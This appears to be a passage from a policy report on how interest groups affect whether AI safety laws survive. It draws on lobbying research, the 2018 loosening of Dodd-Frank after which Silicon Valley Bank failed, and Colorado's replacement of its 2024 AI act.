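Borkholder and colleagues attribute the loss partly to where taxi owners had political contacts. Cities regulate taxis in Texas and most other states, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, so owners dealt with council members and city officials. They rarely had the same relationships with state legislators, who also knew less about the trade and were easier to convince that ride-hailing was a different business. When ride-hailing companies moved the decision to the state capital, the taxi owners' local allies could no longer protect them. Supporters of state AI rules could lose the protection of their state allies in the same way if Congress pre-empts those rules.

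This can't be the whole explanation, because taxi owners were losing in city halls too. *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that regulators approved the new services in 77.5 percent of them. The presence of established taxi interests limited approval only somewhat.

Taxis were also unpopular. Thelen (2018) argues in *Regulating Uber* that Uber isolated a disliked "taxi monopoly" and presented itself as the champion of consumer choice. State bills on ride-hailing typically won more than 70 percent support from each party. But car dealers kept the laws that protect them even though polls favoured Tesla, so an unpopular position alone does not ensure a trade's defeat.

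Several differences between the two trades together offer a better explanation. People take rides far more often than they buy cars, so Uber's customers had more reason to complain to a politician, and Uber could easily ask them to do so through its app. Car dealers already had state laws and state associations when Tesla arrived, while taxi owners depended on city ordinances. Taxis also do most of their business in cities, so many rural and suburban legislators had few taxi owners to answer to.

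Taxi owners in Germany did much better against Uber. Thelen attributes this to their national association, which acted almost immediately, before Uber could build a loyal following. The association took the dispute to courts and regulators, where it could stress that Uber was breaking the law. Politicians of the main parties largely agreed. Sweden's taxi operators joined unions and tax authorities in arguing that untaxed drivers undermined the welfare state. The government barred Uber's cheapest service but adapted its rules so that another could continue. American owners might have gained from a faster national response, but they would still have faced separate regulators in hundreds of cities.

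### What a random sample of lobbying contests found

Car dealers and taxi owners attract attention because their contests were unusual. In *Does Money Buy Power?*, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) looked for a more typical picture of lobbying in Washington. They drew organisations at random from the federal lobbying register, giving more weight to those that lobbied more, and asked each about the issue it had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues. An issue could be included even if it had never made the news or become a bill.

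After more than 300 interviews, the researchers sorted everyone active on an issue into sides. A side included all the groups and officials who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. The researchers measured each side's money, members and government allies, and recorded which side had won by the end of that Congress and by the end of the next.

The side with more resources won about half the time. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of 64 issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent. The side with more members did about as well, winning 53 percent. Across all eight measures of resources, the side with more won between 45 and 56 percent of the time.

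Leech and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the bigger spenders would win more like 80 percent of contests, or at least 60 percent. Their results rule out 80 percent, but 60 percent is harder to exclude. If the true rate were 60 percent, the bigger spenders would still win 52 percent or less of a sample of 64 contests about one time in ten.

They offer several reasons why money predicted so little. Rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over prices, lobbied together for a programme that paid for patients' drugs. Each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500, and they got the additional funding. Heavy lobbying by one side also tends to prompt the other side to lobby.

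Even a coalition with broad support can fail. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal of a 3 percent tax on phone bills, no organised group opposed it, and only two House members voted against it in May 2000. The Senate put the bill off because its leaders had other priorities. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill that was vetoed for other reasons, and by the next session the budget surplus was gone.

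The study may also understate the influence of wealthy industries, because existing law already contains the results of their earlier lobbying. A wealthy industry that "loses" may only have failed to improve a position that was already good. Leech and colleagues note that changing a policy is harder than preventing a change. That should help protect AI safety rules from repeal, though less from being quietly weakened while officials implement them.

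### Credit unions against banks

One of the 98 issues, a contest between credit unions and banks, is closer to the car dealers' case. A credit union is a non-profit lender that serves people with something in common, such as employees of a hospital or school district. Credit unions want a broad definition of who may join, but banks want a narrow one because credit unions offer cheap services and pay no federal income tax. Credit unions were merging and opening branches in new communities when the dispute came before Congress again in 1999.

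The banks have repeatedly lost this argument despite having money, many lobbyists and contacts in every congressional district. When they won in court, the question went back to Congress, which could rewrite the law. A bank lobbyist told the researchers that banks had raised the credit unions' tax exemption with newspaper editors but failed to persuade them, because "no one wants to tax mom and pop". Credit unions also had the support of their federal regulator, whose main job was to keep the industry sound.

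The credit unions' advantages were public affection and an ally inside government. Reach does not explain this result, since the banks had it too. The role of the ally fits the wider study. When whole sides were compared, the only resource that correlated with success was support from mid-level allies, such as committee leaders and senior department officials, and even that correlation was weak, at 0.17 or less. For AI safety rules, this is some reason to value the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, provided that its staff come to see the rules as their responsibility.

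### Location, size and control of trade associations

Leech and colleagues did not compare dispersed industries with concentrated ones. Research on trade protection comes closer, because researchers can measure import barriers across many industries. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt's *Industrial Location and Protection* (1999) distinguishes how close together an industry's workplaces are from how many political districts they fall in. In the United States, industries were most likely to get protection when their workplaces were close together but spread across many districts.

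Matilde Bombardini found in *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation* (2008) that American industries received more trade protection when their firms varied widely in size. Only the larger firms find lobbying worth its fixed cost. Moshary and Slattery's finding that car dealers lobbied more after mergers is consistent with this. Neither trade study directly tests how local firms fare against a powerful domestic industry, since import barriers mostly hurt foreign producers and scattered buyers.

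If the larger firms pay for the lobbying, they may also decide its goals. For *Who Governs the Business Association?*, Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026) obtained governing documents from 112 American business associations and found that about three quarters gave members an equal vote. One in ten based votes on a member's size or contributions, and 6 percent gave ordinary members no vote on the board. Many of the requested documents were missing, so these shares are only a rough guide.

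Members' fees were less equal than their votes. About 87 percent of the associations with available data charged some members more than others, and the typical top rate was almost four times the lowest. Publicly traded companies with a seat on an association's board had more than eight times the assets of other public companies in the same industry. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to do their own lobbying.

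An association became somewhat more likely to lobby after a company that lobbied joined its board. The effect was concentrated among large companies and associations whose boards changed slowly. Egerod and colleagues could trace only a small share of board members to public companies, so their results are a weaker guide to associations of family firms, such as car dealers' associations.

Large members can go as far as forcing others out of a lobby group. In December 2017 the Financial Services Roundtable, which lobbied for big financial firms, restricted membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. Thirty-seven firms had to leave, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was about to become the Roundtable's chairman.

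Large technology companies can join general business associations, and small members may not know what position an association has taken in their name. When an association claims to speak for small businesses on AI, a legislator should therefore ask who funds and governs it.

The same research found that associations in industries with many owners are only slightly poorer than those in concentrated industries. When an industry's concentration doubles, its association's budget is about 8 percent larger on average. But fewer than half of the 1,695 associations that Egerod and colleagues matched to tax records had registered to lobby the federal government at any time from 1998 to 2019, so an association with members and a budget may still have no experience of national politics.

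### When scattered businesses win

None of these studies counts how often dispersed businesses beat concentrated ones, so there is little evidence that they "often" win. The best-known examples are also a biased sample. Car dealers are famous because they kept winning, which left decades of statutes and lawsuits to study. A trade that gave up early or never organised leaves far less to study. Random sampling only reduces this problem, because Leech and colleagues began with registered lobbyists and would have missed any dispute in which the weaker side never hired a lobbyist and the stronger side never needed one.

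The cases point to several conditions that make a win more likely. A group is helped by being organised at the level of government that will make the final decision, as car dealers were and taxi owners were not. It also helps if the public likes the group, or if customers who dislike its position can't easily act on that. A demand is easier to win when it places little burden on the other side, and the repair campaign reduced that burden by exempting whole industries. Allies help too. Credit unions had their regulator, and car dealers had General Motors and Ford on their side when they fought Tesla in Michigan. The cases are too few and too different to show which of these conditions matters most.

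Small firms meet some of these conditions on AI, but few have a reason to fight for AI safety rules in particular. Dealers, repair shops and taxi owners all fought over their own income, but a restaurant or a plumbing firm earns no more when a frontier developer has to publish a risk assessment.

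## Community banks and the loosening of financial rules in 2018

Small firms with no stake in a rule can still affect whether it survives, because larger firms can argue for repeal in their name. In 2018 Congress relaxed supervision of large regional banks through a law that many supporters presented as relief for small local banks. The law loosened rules from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed only eight years earlier in response to the 2008 financial crisis.

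### What Dodd-Frank required

Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, to apply stricter standards to every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests of whether a bank had enough capital to survive a crisis. Each bank also had to hold assets it could sell quickly if it lost funding, limit its exposure to any one borrower or trading partner, and write a "living will" explaining how to wind it down safely.

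About 38 banks were in this group in September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*, a briefing for members of Congress. They ranged from JPMorgan Chase, with almost $2.6 trillion in assets, to regional lenders such as Zions, with $66 billion. Many supporters of strict rules for the largest banks, including some prominent regulators, thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. They thought the failure of an ordinary regional lender was unlikely to endanger the financial system, and that compliance probably cost such a bank more in proportion to its size. But nobody could reliably predict which failures would spread, and a low threshold was at least simple to apply.

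### How small banks became the argument

Community banks, usually defined as those with less than $10 billion in assets, were never subject to these standards, but they had other complaints about the post-crisis rules. The 2018 law exempted most of them from the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, and offered them a simpler way to meet capital requirements. It also reduced their legal risk on mortgages they kept instead of selling, and cut some lenders' reporting duties.

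Democrats from rural states, including Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Jon Tester of Montana, helped negotiate the bill and promoted it as help for community banks and credit unions. Critics of the $50 billion threshold extended the argument to regional banks, describing them as traditional lenders, much like community banks and unlike Wall Street firms.

Arnold & Porter (2018) told clients that the law primarily benefited community banks but also had key provisions for midsized and larger ones. Shearman & Sterling's *First Major Dodd Frank Reform Bill* (2018) called the increase in the main asset threshold, from $50 billion to $250 billion, the law's hallmark. A bank with $300 million in assets gained nothing from that change because it was already below the old threshold.

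The bill also let consumers freeze their credit reports and kept certain medical debts off veterans' records, which gave legislators several popular reasons to vote for it. The Senate passed it by 67 to 31 in March 2018 and the House by 258 to 159 in May (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, 2018, *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*). In the Senate, 50 Republicans, 16 Democrats and one independent voted for it. In the House, 225 Republicans and 33 Democrats voted for it, and only one Republican voted against it. President Trump signed it on 24 May.

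### Who else gained

The law divided the 38 banks into three groups:

| Assets | Banks in September 2017 | Treatment after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| $50–100 billion | 5 | Free of the enhanced standards, except for a risk committee |
| $100–250 billion | 20 | Stress tests run by the Fed; most other standards at the Fed's discretion |
| Over $250 billion, or important to the global financial system | 13 | Enhanced standards still apply automatically |

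The 25 banks in the first two rows included American Express, Ally and SunTrust. Ten of them were American arms of foreign banks, whose treatment Congress left largely to the Fed. Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets also gained. The Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* shows that the threshold for stress tests that banks run themselves rose from $10 billion to $250 billion.

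A separate provision benefited some of the largest banks. It let custody banks, which hold securities for investors such as mutual funds, leave some of their central bank deposits out of one capital calculation. Bank of New York Mellon had $36 billion at the Fed at the end of 2017 and could hold $6 less capital for every $100 that qualified. If all its deposits there qualified, it would need about $2.2 billion less capital under that rule. State Street would need $1.5 billion less and Northern Trust, which faced a lower requirement, about $0.7 billion less.

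The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the higher threshold would add $114 million to the federal deficit over ten years, partly because it would make a large bank slightly more likely to fail.

### The dispute over Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, had passed $50 billion in assets by September 2017. It would have come under the enhanced standards after four consecutive quarters above $50 billion, but Congress raised the threshold before that happened. By the end of 2022, SVB had grown to about $209 billion, still below the new threshold.

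Ninety-four percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities and sought new capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers for failing to control its risks, and the Fed's supervisors for underestimating the problems and then doing too little about them. He also concluded that the Fed's response to the 2018 law, along with a shift in supervisory policy, had impeded effective supervision. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank sceptical of that last conclusion, lists all four findings.

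The looser rules under the 2018 law had let SVB operate with lower capital and liquidity requirements. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's judgment that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient.

In September 2023 the Fed's Inspector General criticised supervisors for not adjusting their approach as SVB grew and for not scrutinising how rising interest rates would affect its investments, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB* (2023). The law firm Davis Polk took this as support for the other side, arguing in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) that the Inspector General had not blamed the looser rules for weak supervision, except during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and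 $100 billion in assets. That exception is significant because Congress itself had removed banks of that size from the stricter regime.

Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, commissioned a new review from the consulting firm Starling and announced its first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling blamed a culture in which examiners thought it safer to do nothing than to risk a mistake. Bowman said the 2018 law's mandate to tailor rules to different banks had not caused the delays in supervision. She also cleared Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, who had left the post in October 2021, before SVB's weaknesses became most apparent.

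Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an attempt to rewrite history, and the Fed has not released the full text. In a June 2026 letter, senators wrote that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Quarles, whom they described as the architect of the Fed's 2019 deregulation of large banks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Bowman had voted for that deregulation as a governor.

Even if Starling is right about the examiners, much of the 2023 review still stands. Slow supervision explains why nobody forced SVB to fix its problems, but the review also criticised the requirements the bank had to meet. A bank with more capital and cash can survive longer under the same timid examiners. The 2019 rules stayed in force after Quarles left, so the date of his departure doesn't settle much. The evidence suggests that the looser rules weakened SVB, but it does not show that the old ones would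 have saved it.

After the failure, Barr promised to revisit the rules for banks above $100 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported. But *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Fed now plans to raise the size at which tougher standards apply to banks. The large failure therefore did not secure a lasting return to stricter rules, even though official reviewers had linked it to looser ones.

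### Why some reforms last

*Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to reforms after they pass, comparing cases that include airline deregulation, taxes and farm subsidies. *How to sustain reforms*, a review of the book by Kelman (2008), explains that these reforms served the general public without the support of powerful interest groups. AI safety rules are in the same position.

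The theory builds on policy feedback, the idea that a policy, once in force, can change the politics around it. Social Security, for instance, helped turn older Americans into the country's most politically active age group by giving them money and a benefit to defend. A reform with diffuse benefits rarely produces such a group because each person gains too little, so the reform needs other protection, such as new institutions and businesses that have reorganised around the new rules.

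In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines, allowing them to compete and scheduling the closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected them from competition. Once the agency closed, an airline that wanted the old system back had no agency to lobby. Carriers changed their strategies and internal organisation to suit a competitive market, and those that could not adapt merged or went out of business. The surviving companies had invested in the new system, and some of its natural opponents had disappeared.

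Congress never repealed the Tax Reform Act of 1986, but it gradually filled the tax code with exceptions again. The act had closed many loopholes to make the tax system simpler and more neutral, but it left in place the procedures through which Congress had created them, so lobbyists could return to the same committees and ask for new ones. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president.

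Five years before the 2018 banking law, Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, doubted that Dodd-Frank would last. When Dodd-Frank passed, an overwhelming majority of voters, including six in ten Republicans, wanted tighter regulation of banks. But few voters could see how they benefited, and the act left much of the detail to regulators whom the industry could lobby. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on it. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. Patashnik and Zelizer also saw little sign that banks had changed their core culture the way airlines had changed their business. They predicted that as memories of the crisis faded, opponents would find it easier to call the rules unnecessary.

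Events in 2018 largely fit this account, but they support it less than they might seem to. Patashnik and Zelizer expected Wall Street to weaken the act over time, but regional banks won the largest change, and the biggest banks remained under the strict standards. Patashnik and Zelizer also drew on only a few selected cases, and they present their article as a synthesis and do not claim to have tested the theory rigorously.

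They note that laws passed over heavy opposition are more likely to be amended later. This is encouraging for Illinois's AI audit law, which passed almost unanimously, but broad early support can vanish quickly. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare, paid for partly by a premium on richer pensioners. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would owe the maximum of $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

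The state AI safety laws are weakly entrenched by Patashnik's standards. New York's new office and Illinois's auditors may come to defend them, but the developers have little invested in the rules and could stop filing incident reports the day after repeal at no cost.

Airline deregulation is also an imperfect model for AI. It lasted partly because Congress abolished an agency, while AI safety rules depend on one, so developers will always have officials to lobby. The Clean Air Act, which Patashnik and Zelizer name as another lasting reform with diffuse benefits, is the closer parallel because it also requires government to keep enforcing rules against companies.

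### Regulating before an industry gains power

Supporters of AI safety rules could try to act while developers are still politically weak. The economist Steven Callander describes AI policy as a race. Officials learn what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it, but wider use also makes the industry richer and more powerful. By the time officials know which rules they need, companies may be strong enough to block them. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) gives the example of cryptocurrency companies, which used their enormous market values to become the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

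In this account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers and customers can deliver, where those votes are, how much the public sympathises with it, and how much money it has. Money is the easiest of these for AI developers to acquire, and their industry was already spending heavily on campaigns by the 2026 elections.

Illinois adopted its audit requirement despite that spending. This is evidence against the idea that the opportunity ends as soon as an industry starts to spend, but it is weak evidence because the state laws cost developers so little.

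Dodd-Frank is harder to reconcile with Callander's argument about acting early. Congress imposed it on one of the country's oldest and richest industries because the financial crisis had made inaction politically dangerous. The banks showed their power more clearly in the following years, when they slowed the rulemaking and then won higher thresholds. Acting early may therefore matter less for passing a rule than for giving institutions and supporters time to form around it before the industry regains its influence.

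Early rules also risk being bad, since officials know least at the start. Callander proposes giving an independent agency clear authority over AI in advance, so that it can update the rules as it learns. But an agency that can tighten rules can usually relax them too. The Fed, which is among the most independent agencies in American government, used its discretion to loosen bank rules in 2019.

Callander also suggests keeping the richest parts of an industry separate from those with many jobs and a sympathetic public image. The banking law shows what can happen when the two combine. Regional banks had far more at stake in the $250 billion threshold, while community banks were more numerous, more widely spread and better liked.

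### Small firms and AI rules

Exempting small firms removes their reason to fight a law. California's SB 53 largely does this by applying its heavier duties only to very large developers.

Dodd-Frank had spared community banks from its strictest supervision in the same way, but they had grievances about other financial rules, so Congress could combine relief for them and for regional banks in one bill. The same could happen with AI. Rules on hiring software do reach small employers, and opponents of state AI laws already use small firms as spokesmen. A bill could ease those rules while also raising the thresholds for frontier developers, and a legislator could vote for it as help for local business.

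Supporters of AI safety rules could make such a bargain harder by addressing small firms' complaints early and separately. If community banks had already won simpler capital and mortgage rules, regional banks would have had a less sympathetic case in 2018. They might still have won, because many regulators thought the $50 billion threshold was too low.

Keeping frontier rules in their own statute gives them limited protection, because Congress or a state legislature can amend several statutes in one bill. The thresholds also need watching, because California's yearly review of which developers SB 53 should cover will give companies a regular opportunity to ask for higher thresholds.

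## Local employers and Colorado's AI law

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and health care. The law put duties on the companies that build AI and on the employers, landlords, hospitals and schools that use it. In May 2026, about seven weeks before those duties would have begun, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. Throughout those two years, critics complained about the burden on Colorado businesses, and the legislators judging those complaints had little technical help of their own.

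### Where state legislators get their bills

Most state legislators need another income, and many share a small staff. NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), from the National Conference of State Legislatures, sorts the states into three groups, using figures from 2014 and 2015:

| Type of legislature | States | Time spent, as share of a full-time job | Average pay | Average total staff |
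|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 10 | 84% | $82,358 | 1,250 |
| Hybrid | 26 | 74% | $41,110 | 469 |
| Part-time | 14 | 57% | $18,449 | 160 |

Colorado has a hybrid legislature, between full-time and part-time, and NCSL (2024) lists a salary of $43,977 for members whose terms began in 2023. Legislative sessions nationwide average 120 days, by NCSL's count. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with AI safety laws, all have full-time legislatures. They are also large, rich states that Democrats control, so it is hard to say how much their larger staffs mattered.

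A legislator who wants to pass a law needs an idea, a draft, research and witnesses for the hearing. An interest group can supply all of these for free. The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff compare this kind of lobbying to a matching grant, because it mostly helps legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. It starts to become legislative capture when legislators have no other source of help, because they then have time to pass only the bills that somebody else has written for them.

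The best-known supplier of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973. Legislators and companies both belong to it, and they sit on joint task forces that draft bills the legislators can introduce in their own states. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) reports that about 2,000 state legislators, roughly a third of the national total, were members at the time. They paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000.

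Hertel-Fernandez used an internal ALEC document that listed the 231 laws states had enacted from its model bills in 1995, including 21 in Virginia. The study compared each state's total with an index of legislative pay, resources and session length, and with a survey from the same year in which legislators reported how they divided their time. It covered 49 states, because Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year, and controlled for how liberal each state's government was.

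The statistical model predicts about 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state where they spent the largest. The median state enacted three. States with better-resourced legislatures also enacted fewer ALEC laws. Hertel-Fernandez suggests that scarce resources matter most where legislators are already conservative, but the estimate for that combination is close to zero and very imprecise.

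The list of laws came from ALEC itself, which had a reason to claim credit. It told its corporate members in a newsletter that "nowhere else can you get a return that high". The results also cover only one year, three decades ago.

In 2019 USA TODAY, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much larger count. Their software compared nearly a million bills with known model bills and found at least 10,000 near-copies introduced over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, was stunned when reporters told him he had sponsored 72. The software missed bills that reworded a model bill's ideas, so the true number is higher. Even so, 10,000 is only about 1 percent of the bills examined.

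*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compared more than 1,000 model bills with over 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies. It found that legislators wrote their own text or borrowed from another state more often than they copied model bills. The finding covers only that kind of state bill, and legislators might depend more on model bills when the subject is more technical. But borrowing from other states has helped AI safety rules, since New York rewrote its law to resemble California's.

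Well-staffed legislatures take bills from outsiders too. California records which outside groups write bills, and *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022) uses those records to study the groups' role. The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 worked this way. When a legislature is short of staff, anyone with a usable draft has an opening. AI safety groups can supply one as well as companies can, though companies can afford to do so in more states.

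Interest groups spent more than $2.2 billion lobbying state governments in 2021, Pluribus News reported, although about half the states do not require disclosure of this spending. OpenSecrets has lower figures of $1.8 billion for 2022 and $1.4 billion for 2023, according to NBC News' *Groups spent record $4.2 billion in 2023 lobbying federal lawmakers, report says*. These totals are only a rough guide. Lobbying spending in Colorado grew from $32 million in 2012 to $56.7 million in 2021. OPB's *Spending on lobbying in Washington state has doubled in a decade* (2025) links such growth to deadlock in Congress, which has led lobbyists to turn to the states.

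Large technology companies and their trade groups tripled their lobbying spending in 19 states between 2013 and 2023, from at least $4.4 million to $13.4 million, according to an analysis for Pluribus News. These are small sums for such companies.

### What the 2024 act required

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful bias in decisions that software makes or heavily influences. It applied to "consequential decisions" in education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Under the act, a company that sold software for ranking job applicants would be a developer, and a Denver hotel that used the software to hire staff would be a deployer.

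Developers of AI systems and the businesses that used them both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out what would count as reasonable care. A developer had to give its customers documentation, publish a summary of its systems, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

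The hotel had more obligations. It had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review the software every year. It also had to let rejected applicants correct their data and appeal to a human, publish a statement about its systems, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip some of these steps under certain conditions, so the smallest firms had less to fear than people implied in the public debate.

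Some industries had already secured another way to comply with the law. Insurers counted as compliant if they followed the state's existing rules on algorithms, and banks and credit unions did too if their own regulators had suitable rules. Most other local employers had no such alternative.

The House passed the final version 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that follows the law from the consumers' side. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that industry critics immediately objected to the act's breadth, its possible burden on Colorado businesses that adopt AI, and uncertainty about how to comply.

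### Two years of delay

The duties were supposed to begin on 1 February 2026. After attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 session, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026. According to the Colorado House Democrats, Polis convened a task force that met for six months to look for a compromise between businesses and consumers.

Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed the state would not enforce the old law over the summer while a new one was on its way. By that point an employer could reasonably have stopped preparing.

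The legislature then passed the rewrite, SB 26-189, in less than two weeks. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, had sponsored the original act and led the effort to replace it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill reached the Senate on 1 May 2026 and the House on 7 May. The House passed it two days later by 57 to 6. The Senate approved the final version on 12 May by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

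The signed text is 24 pages long. Legislators could hardly have worked through it in that time, so most of them must have trusted the bargain the task force had struck. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's account, traces the changes to the task force's recommendations.

Much therefore depends on who advises the legislature. *Where U.S. State Policy and HCI (Mis)align* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, partly because policymakers lacked expertise. The 18 committees that had published reports consistently gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, and tended to discuss the risks briefly and vaguely.

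The new act dropped the costliest duties on deployers and kept most of the rights of the people affected:

| Deployer's duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No, though discrimination law still applies |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess each system's impact and review it yearly | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
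| Tell people that AI is involved | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer review by a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The legislature also removed developers' duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. The reporting duties it removed for both groups were the part of the 2024 act closest to the incident reports that AI safety laws require.

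### What hospitals, schools and businesses said

By the Senate committee's hearing on 5 May, most organised groups found the rewrite acceptable. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the Colorado Hospital Association, the Colorado Association of School Executives, the Colorado Technology Association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and a disability coalition among the bill's supporters. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports, two labour organisations and the trade association for credit bureaus asked for amendments, but nobody testified against the bill.

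The text of the law helps explain why hospitals and schools were content with it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts health care providers from most of its duties, except when they make employment decisions. Only providers that operate from a location in Colorado qualify. They still have to give patients a general notice that they use technology covered by the law, and a fuller explanation when it helps decide who gets financial assistance. Schools can meet most of the requirements through their existing procedures under federal student privacy law.

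Hospitals and school districts are often among the largest employers in a legislator's district, so one would expect them to win these concessions. The hearing record does not show how hard they pushed for them. Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, called the bill "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

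The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general must finish writing the detailed rules by the same date. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work and assumed it would take two fifths of one additional employee's time. Until 2030, the attorney general must give most violators 60 days to fix a problem before suing, if it can be fixed. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so an employer who ignores them runs a fairly small risk.

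### Duties on users and duties on developers

Colorado's first AI act required some employers to write impact assessments, which gave AI developers allies they would have struggled to recruit. These employers will lobby against the requirement for their own reasons, and they can send a local manager to meet the legislator.

New York's RAISE Act avoids burdening local employers by using the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. A hospital that buys a chatbot has nothing to file under either law. Colorado's 2026 act doesn't exempt firms based on how many employees they have. It limits the burden because it has lighter requirements for everyone and excludes routine tools such as spell-checkers and simple spreadsheets.

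The pattern fits the record so far. Colorado's original act never took effect, while AI safety laws have passed in three states. But other explanations fit too. Impact assessments cost more than publishing a safety plan that a company has already written. Colorado's governor had doubts about the act from the start, and the state faced a lawsuit and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Goodwin also points out that European Union bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the EU's AI Act, without any involvement from Colorado's employers.

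A bill can fail even if it spares local employers. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at developers of the largest models. Colorado's experience suggests at most that duties on deployers add opponents who are well placed to reach legislators.

Once local employers have duties, they may want developers to have some too, because an employer cannot explain a decision made by software it does not understand. Under the 2026 act, a developer must tell deployers what its system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail, and must notify them of important updates. If the system contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. A contract clause that makes one of them cover the other's share is generally void.

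Suppose a hotel's software unlawfully screens out older applicants. Colorado's law prevents the software company from using a contract to make the hotel pay for the company's own mistakes, so the hotel has a reason to defend that part of the law against developers who would like to remove it.

This protection has a gap when it comes to the largest AI companies, because a developer is liable under the act only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to. If the hotel uses a general chatbot to rank applicants and the chatbot's terms forbid this, the hotel may be left with the liability. Local employers could therefore bear more of the risk from frontier models than from specialised hiring software, and that might in time turn some of them against frontier developers.

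### How national groups recruit small firms

In October 2026, members of the US Chamber of Commerce's Small Business Council visited House and Senate offices in Washington. They described how AI helps their companies and asked for a single national framework to replace what the Chamber's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) calls a "patchwork of 50 different rules". Whether such a framework would remove state AI safety laws depends on its wording.

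The laws in dispute have little to do with what these owners described. Traci Tapani of Wyoming Machine turned a scanned shipping document into a spreadsheet in about a minute. Neither Colorado's act nor SB 53 would have required anything of that company. But Michael Canty, who runs Alloy Precision Technologies in Ohio, said its human resources department uses AI in recruitment, the kind of use Colorado regulates.

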